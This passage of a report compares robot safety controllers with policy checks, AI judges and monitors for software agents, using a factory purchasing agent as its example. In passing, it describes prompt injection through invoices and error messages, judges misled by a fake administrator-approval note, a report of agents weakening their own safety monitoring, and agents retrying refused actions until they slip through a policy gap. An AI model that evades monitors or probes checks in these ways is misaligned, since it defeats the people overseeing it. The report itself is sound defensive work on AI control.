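Another approach is to fix the plan before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), uses two models. As *SPA* (2026) explains, one turns the user's request into a program and never sees the data the program later retrieves. The other reads that untrusted data but cannot change the program. Each tool call must also satisfy a policy before it runs.

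For the factory, the program might read the new invoices, add up the amounts and email the total to the manager. If an invoice contains the words "send €1,900 to this account", the program can't carry out that instruction because it has no step that makes a payment.

*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to websites with a system called Baya. Planning is harder there because an agent often doesn't know which buttons and forms a site has until it moves through the site. The researchers therefore studied each site by hand and wrote a documented set of operations for it. Baya's planning model writes a Python program using those operations, and a separate program runs it on the live site. If the run fails, the planner receives only restricted information about the error, to prevent attackers from sending it instructions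 through error messages.

On 581 website tasks, Baya completed 77.8%, compared with 66.7% for an ordinary agent that could use the sites' programming interfaces and 55.1% for one that could use only a browser. In a separate security test, no attacks succeeded against Baya, while 16.2% and 25.5% succeeded against the other two, respectively. Baya was much slower, taking about 327 seconds per task compared with 87 for the agent that used the programming interfaces. Another serious drawback is that someone has to repeat the preparation for every new website. Chow and colleagues leave automating it to future work.

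Some requests don't fit this design. If a manager tells the agent to do whatever an email says, nobody can set the steps before the agent reads the email. For such requests, Sapien writes part of the policy after the agent has fetched the source the user named. An attacker who can edit that source can then influence that part of the policy.

Baya's guarantee covers which operations the agent may carry out, not how well it chooses among them. A dishonest seller could still write a product description that leads the agent to buy a counterfeit, and Chow and colleagues exclude this from their security claim. Progent has the same limitation when an attacker persuades an agent to prefer one valid product over another. For the purchasing agent, a short list of approved suppliers excludes most dishonest sellers, but it can't ensure the agent picks the right item from an honest one.

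### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious proposal would check the consequences of an action as well as the action itself. Dalrymple and colleagues call this "guaranteed safe AI" and give it three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Where a full proof isn't possible, it may produce an upper limit on the probability of harm.

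For the purchasing agent, the world model could cover stock, deliveries and which bracket fits which product. The specification might require that the probability of wasting more than €1,000 in a month stays below one in 1,000. A verifier could reject the order for wrong-length brackets even though the supplier and the amount are acceptable. But if someone had entered the wrong length in the world model, the verifier would certify the wrong order, and its proof would still be valid because it applies only to the world that the model describes.

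Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide enough confidence, especially when someone is looking for weaknesses. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare their proposal to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a better understanding of engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

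The comparison supports the value of good theory, but a bridge is much easier to model than a business. A purchasing agent's results depend on suppliers, prices and people, some of whom may try to deceive it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a priority, but says that sound models of the world are still hard to build. The approach seems most promising for narrow systems with well-understood rules, such as a power grid or software.

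The largest effort described here is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Funded projects* lists its budget as £59 million. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The programme's founders hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

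ARIA has since redirected the programme and plans a wider range of uses for its mathematical tools. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wrote in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ARIA had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper because general AI models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. His successor, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from the AI work to tools that help AI agents write mathematical models and software with proofs of correctness.

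The programme runs until the end of 2027 and is focusing first on cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall, a program that controls network connections and comes with a proof that it follows its specification. At the factory, such a firewall could enforce the agent's network allowlist with far less risk of a programming error. It would still let through the order for the wrong brackets, because that order goes to an approved supplier over a permitted connection.

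## Where the comparison between robots and software agents holds and fails

A robot's safety controller and a program that checks an agent's payments both stop actions that another component proposes. Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, adapt the safety filters of control theory to agents that run on language models. *GURU* (2026) applies the Simplex architecture to AI agents for engineering work, with a rules engine between the agents and the validated software. *Functional-Safety Framing*, a page in one vendor's documentation, calls safely executing an unreliable component's proposals "structurally similar" to a problem that industrial safety engineers have worked on for a generation.

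Other authors are more cautious. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing language models' advice to industry, separates the model from an independent evaluator but acknowledges that this doesn't provide the formal guarantees of a verified safety system. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, consider Simplex relevant but write that how to adapt such ideas to language-driven controllers "remains an open question". Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects that AI developers have borrowed methods designed for hardware that fails at random.

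### Matching the parts

The table compares the robot arm at the bench with the factory's software purchasing agent. The ratings in the last column are this report's own analysis and don't come from the works cited.

| Robot arm | Software agent | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Task program | The AI model and its instructions | Close, since safety should not depend on either |
| Safety controller | Policy check on each tool call | Close, if only the check can release the action |
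| Position and distance sensors | Log of actions and results | Partial, since the log may differ from what happened |
| Safe state (standing still) | Halted session | Partial, since earlier actions still have effects |
| Password and checksum on the safety settings | Policy that the agent cannot edit | Close |

A position sensor measures where the arm is, regardless of what the task program commanded, but an action log contains the agent's requests and the tools' replies. If the connection fails just after the bank accepts a payment, the log will contain an error even though the money has gone, and an agent that tries again will pay twice. The factory can compare the log with its bank statement, much as the safety controller compares the two sensors in each joint, but the statement may arrive a day later.

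A halted session is also less definite than a stopped arm. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews agents' reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation, but warns that stopping doesn't undo earlier actions and that developers have no general way to resume. An alert that marks a request as paused confirms only that the system registered a block, not that execution stopped, whereas monitored standstill confirms that an arm has stopped.

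### What transfers

Khlaaf distinguishes between what a system should do and what it must not cause, even when it does its job as specified. For example, a driverless car should move into the correct lane before a turn, but a separate safety requirement forbids it to cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Similarly, the purchasing agent's cap of €5,000 a day applies whether the agent has misread the stock list, followed a fraudster's email or found a real bargain.

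A factory should give credit only for safeguards the agent cannot change. In contact tests, DGUV allows no credit for a limit that isn't a safety function. The equivalent for an agent is to work out the worst it could do if its instructions, its training and every monitor within its reach failed. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. Such a monitor may still catch many mistakes, but the factory should set its caps as if the monitor were absent. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) applies a strict version of this principle to process plants. The language model never has authority to execute anything, a validator checks every proposal, and an engineered fallback takes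 over if the validator rejects one.

**A stated failure rate.** For an agent, a rate per decision is more useful than a rate per hour. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, analyses mathematically which rules a check on an agent's tool calls can enforce. If an AI judge misses a share β of forbidden actions, and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one of H attempts gets through is:

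1 − (1 − β)^H

If the judge misses 5% of forbidden actions, the chance that it misses at least one in 20 independent attempts is 64%. To keep that chance below 5%, the judge could miss no more than about 0.25% of forbidden actions. Showing such a low miss rate with 95% confidence would take about 1,200 forbidden test actions without a miss.

Ray also calibrated 23 AI judges on 132 instructions, 35 of which were attackers' goals. With a permitted miss rate of 5%, every judge had to block every instruction. That result reflects the sample more than the judges, because the method needs at least 19 harmful examples to certify a 5% miss rate, and Ray used only half of the data to set each threshold. With a permitted rate of 10%, one judge missed about 1% of the attackers' goals but blocked 78% of the legitimate instructions. A failure rate is therefore informative only alongside the false-alarm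 rate.

**A margin for reaction time.** OpenAI's monitoring runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it. The loss in that time is roughly:

loss before the stop ≈ payments per minute × largest payment × reaction time in minutes

If the factory can tolerate a loss of €4,000, the monitor takes up to ten minutes to respond and the largest payment is €2,000, the agent may make at most two payments in any ten minutes. Like a stopping-distance limit, this cap has to apply before anything goes wrong. The cap is unnecessary if each payment is held until a check is complete. OpenAI advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

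**Revalidation when the task changes.** Khlaaf proposes that developers define an operational design domain for each AI system, meaning the conditions in which it is meant to work, and assess the risks of each application separately. The term comes from driverless cars. If the purchasing agent starts answering customers' complaints, its payment caps still apply, but nobody has assessed what it might promise a customer.

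A change to the check also calls for new tests, because an agent may try something else when refused. Ray ran an agent on the same 389 tasks with and without a strict AI judge that could block its calls. The judge prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only when it was active. Ray attributes such cases to blocked calls changing what the agent proposed next.

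### Force is a number, but many harms depend on meaning

Ray gives three example rules for an agent that handles email and payments. A program can check two of them exactly, the daily cap on transfers to any one recipient and the ban on sending anything after the user has revoked the agent's access. The third forbids emailing personal data to anyone who isn't on an approved list. Whether an email contains personal data depends on what its words mean, so any judge used to check this rule will sometimes be wrong.

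Text can also mislead a judge that reads it, whereas writing on a bracket can't change a force sensor's reading. Ray added a short note to the harmful instructions, claiming that an administrator had approved them. The miss rate then rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested.

A strict judge can still provide real protection, but it also interferes with the agent's work. When Ray tested one with a live agent in 949 runs, it reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and task success fell from 25% to 18%. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal for checking the changes that AI agents make to cloud systems, has a similar limitation. Its gate strictly enforces the approval procedure, but assurance about what a change means remains probabilistic.

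As with software agents, it is hard to check whether a robot has understood its task. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that force sensors can detect overload but can't verify that a robot has interpreted its task correctly. Integrators deal with this by setting limits on the quantities the safety controller can measure and controlling the remaining risks through the tool, the layout and the choice of workpieces.

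The factory can do the same with its agent. If the agent can read price lists but not personnel files, its emails are much less likely to contain employees' personal data, and the judge matters less. This works for purchasing, but an agent that answers employees' questions about their pay needs those files, so the factory would depend on the judge again.

### Stopping can leave a job half done

Suppose the purchasing agent cancels an order for brackets with one supplier, and the check halts the session just before the agent orders them from another. Every completed action was within the rules, but the factory now has no brackets on the way.

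*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the fallback that Simplex needs as a simple, verified way to maintain or restore safety. Most robot arms can brake as their fallback, but a humanoid may fall if it stops. Software agents have a similar problem, because often no single action is safe at every point in their work.

In a related result, Ray proves that a check that can only allow or block actions can't guarantee, for example, that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. If the check allows a payment, the agent may never send the confirmation, but blocking the payment would also stop an agent that would have sent it.

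An agent can make a violation unavoidable well before the violation is visible. Pandya and colleagues gave an agent a shopping cart with seven items worth $469.89, a budget of $50 and a maximum of five removals before checkout. In one run, an unaided Llama model removed items in a poor order and finished at $118.98. It had already failed after its third removal, because it had only two removals left and the two cheapest of the four remaining items cost $50.99 together. A safety check at checkout could only have blocked the purchase.

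Pandya and colleagues therefore trained a guardrail to predict whether the agent can still recover and to propose a safe action. The guardrail met the budget from seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training, while that Llama model met it from five. In simulated driving, the guardrail reached the goal safely in 77% of runs and failed in 19%. This approach to recovery is promising, but it is still far from the verified fallback that Simplex requires.

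The best answer to this problem is to delay or group the software's effects, which engineers can often do with software but not with a moving arm. Ray points out that a more powerful kind of monitor can enforce the payment rule by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives. Databases similarly group changes into transactions that take effect completely or not at all. For the bracket order, the factory could replace the two separate steps with one tool that cancels the old order only after the new supplier has accepted.

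Engineers have to build a software agent's safe state into each tool it uses, whereas a robot arm's brakes work for almost any task. The safe state is also harder to build when a task involves several companies, and impossible once someone has read an email the agent sent.

### Agents have no table of tolerable harm

The force and pressure limits for collaborative robots draw on experiments with volunteers and on injury studies. No comparable experiment could show how many wrong emails from a software agent a company can tolerate. Khlaaf argues that a tolerable level of risk is hard to set for AI systems because people can't quantify these systems' new and unpredictable failures as they can the failures of control systems.

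But an imperfect number can still be useful. Integrators can test a robot against either the Mainz or the Magdeburg limit for the palm, even though the two differ by a factor of nearly four. A limit on financial loss is also easier to set than a limit on pain, because the factory doesn't need volunteers to decide how much it can afford to lose in a day, and it can adjust the figure as it gains experience.

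This answer is weaker when someone else bears the harm. The table of body limits protects workers from settings that the integrator chooses, while a spending cap that the factory chooses mainly protects the factory. If the agent leaks customers' addresses, the harm falls on customers, who had no part in deciding what was tolerable. Khlaaf's approach of assessing one application at a time may help, since an industry could more easily agree on limits for purchasing agents than for agents in general.

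### PFH does not cover an agent that searches for gaps

A PFH describes parts that fail at random. Khlaaf points out that software failures are systematic: they have a definite cause that remains until someone changes the design. *GURU* cites a study of digital control equipment in nuclear plants in which the main concern about units failing together was faults present in every identical copy.

A software agent may also retry a refused action with different wording, another account or another tool. Suppose one random proposal in a million would get through a gap in the policy. At 1,000 proposals a day, that would happen about once every three years. An agent that uses the reasons for each refusal to adjust its next attempt might find the gap in an afternoon, and every other agent under the same policy could then use it.

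Ray's mathematics shows how quickly a measured failure rate can lose its value. Suppose tests on ordinary cases have limited the risk per task to δ, and an attacker can then raise the judge's miss rate by up to η at each of H steps. The risk could be as high as:

δ + H × η

If δ is 5%, H is 20 and η is 20 percentage points, the sum is 405%. Since no probability can exceed 100%, the original tests no longer guarantee anything.

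Exact rules avoid much of this problem because they don't depend on how often the agent makes a particular proposal. If the program adds up payments correctly and there is no other route to the money, the daily cap holds for every sequence of proposals, so an agent can't exceed it by making more of them. Engineers can aim to prove this instead of estimating a frequency. The 2025 robot standard also treats deliberate interference separately from random faults.

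Proofs are practical only if the rules are simple. Ray shows that if rules use two counters that can go down as well as up, no program can always determine whether the rules will ever block anything. If the rules use totals that only rise, such as the money spent today, a program can determine this under some further restrictions. Even a complete proof doesn't cover a bank password left in a file or a cap set too high.

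### Permitted actions can add up to a forbidden result

Each of an arm's joints can stay within its own speed limit while their combined motion moves the tool too fast. The safety controller can prevent this because it can use the arm's geometry to calculate the combined speed. Once the arm has stopped, its earlier movements don't add to the force of the next contact.

The effects of an agent's actions persist, and no general formula calculates their combined effect. The purchasing agent is allowed to read the customer list and to email suppliers, but doing both could leak the list. Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, argues that assurance requires an accurate model of a system's world, and that language models typically lack an explicit one.

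In tests on models that are now old, Yu and colleagues observed an agent refuse to delete a patient's record, then repeatedly read the database, and finally try to run code that would have removed the record. A check that evaluated each read separately could easily have allowed all of them.

However, the check can keep a record of past actions. For money, a running total is enough, and Ray shows that a program can enforce a separate cap for each recipient, for any number of recipients. The total has to cover every agent that can contribute to the harm, since two agents with separate caps of €5,000 could spend €10,000 between them.

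In July 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that reviews an agent's whole course of action and can pause the session. It can catch combinations of calls that nobody listed in advance and that no single call reveals. But it depends on interpreting what the actions mean, so it belongs above the fixed limits, like the unrated filter above a robot's safety controller.

### Where the pattern is strong, partial and weak

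The ratings below are again this report's analysis. They depend on whether a program can measure the harm of an action before taking it and whether refusing to take it leaves things no worse.

| Fit | Kinds of action | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Payments under a cap, connections to listed servers, use of access that a person can revoke, changes to files that have a protected backup | The program checks exact values, and it can refuse or reverse the action |
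| Partial | Orders with several steps, code that runs in a sandbox, emails to approved recipients | Fixed rules limit how far the harm can spread, but not what the order or email contains, and a halt may come midway |
| Weak | Advice, summaries, negotiation, open-ended research | The harm depends on meaning, may appear much later and has no agreed measure |

A single job can include all of these. The purchasing agent's payments fit the pattern well, and its choice of bracket fits partly. If the agent also advises the manager to drop a reliable supplier, a program can control who receives that advice but not whether it is sound. The factory would need someone who knows the suppliers to check it, and following bad advice could lose the factory far more than the agent's daily cap.
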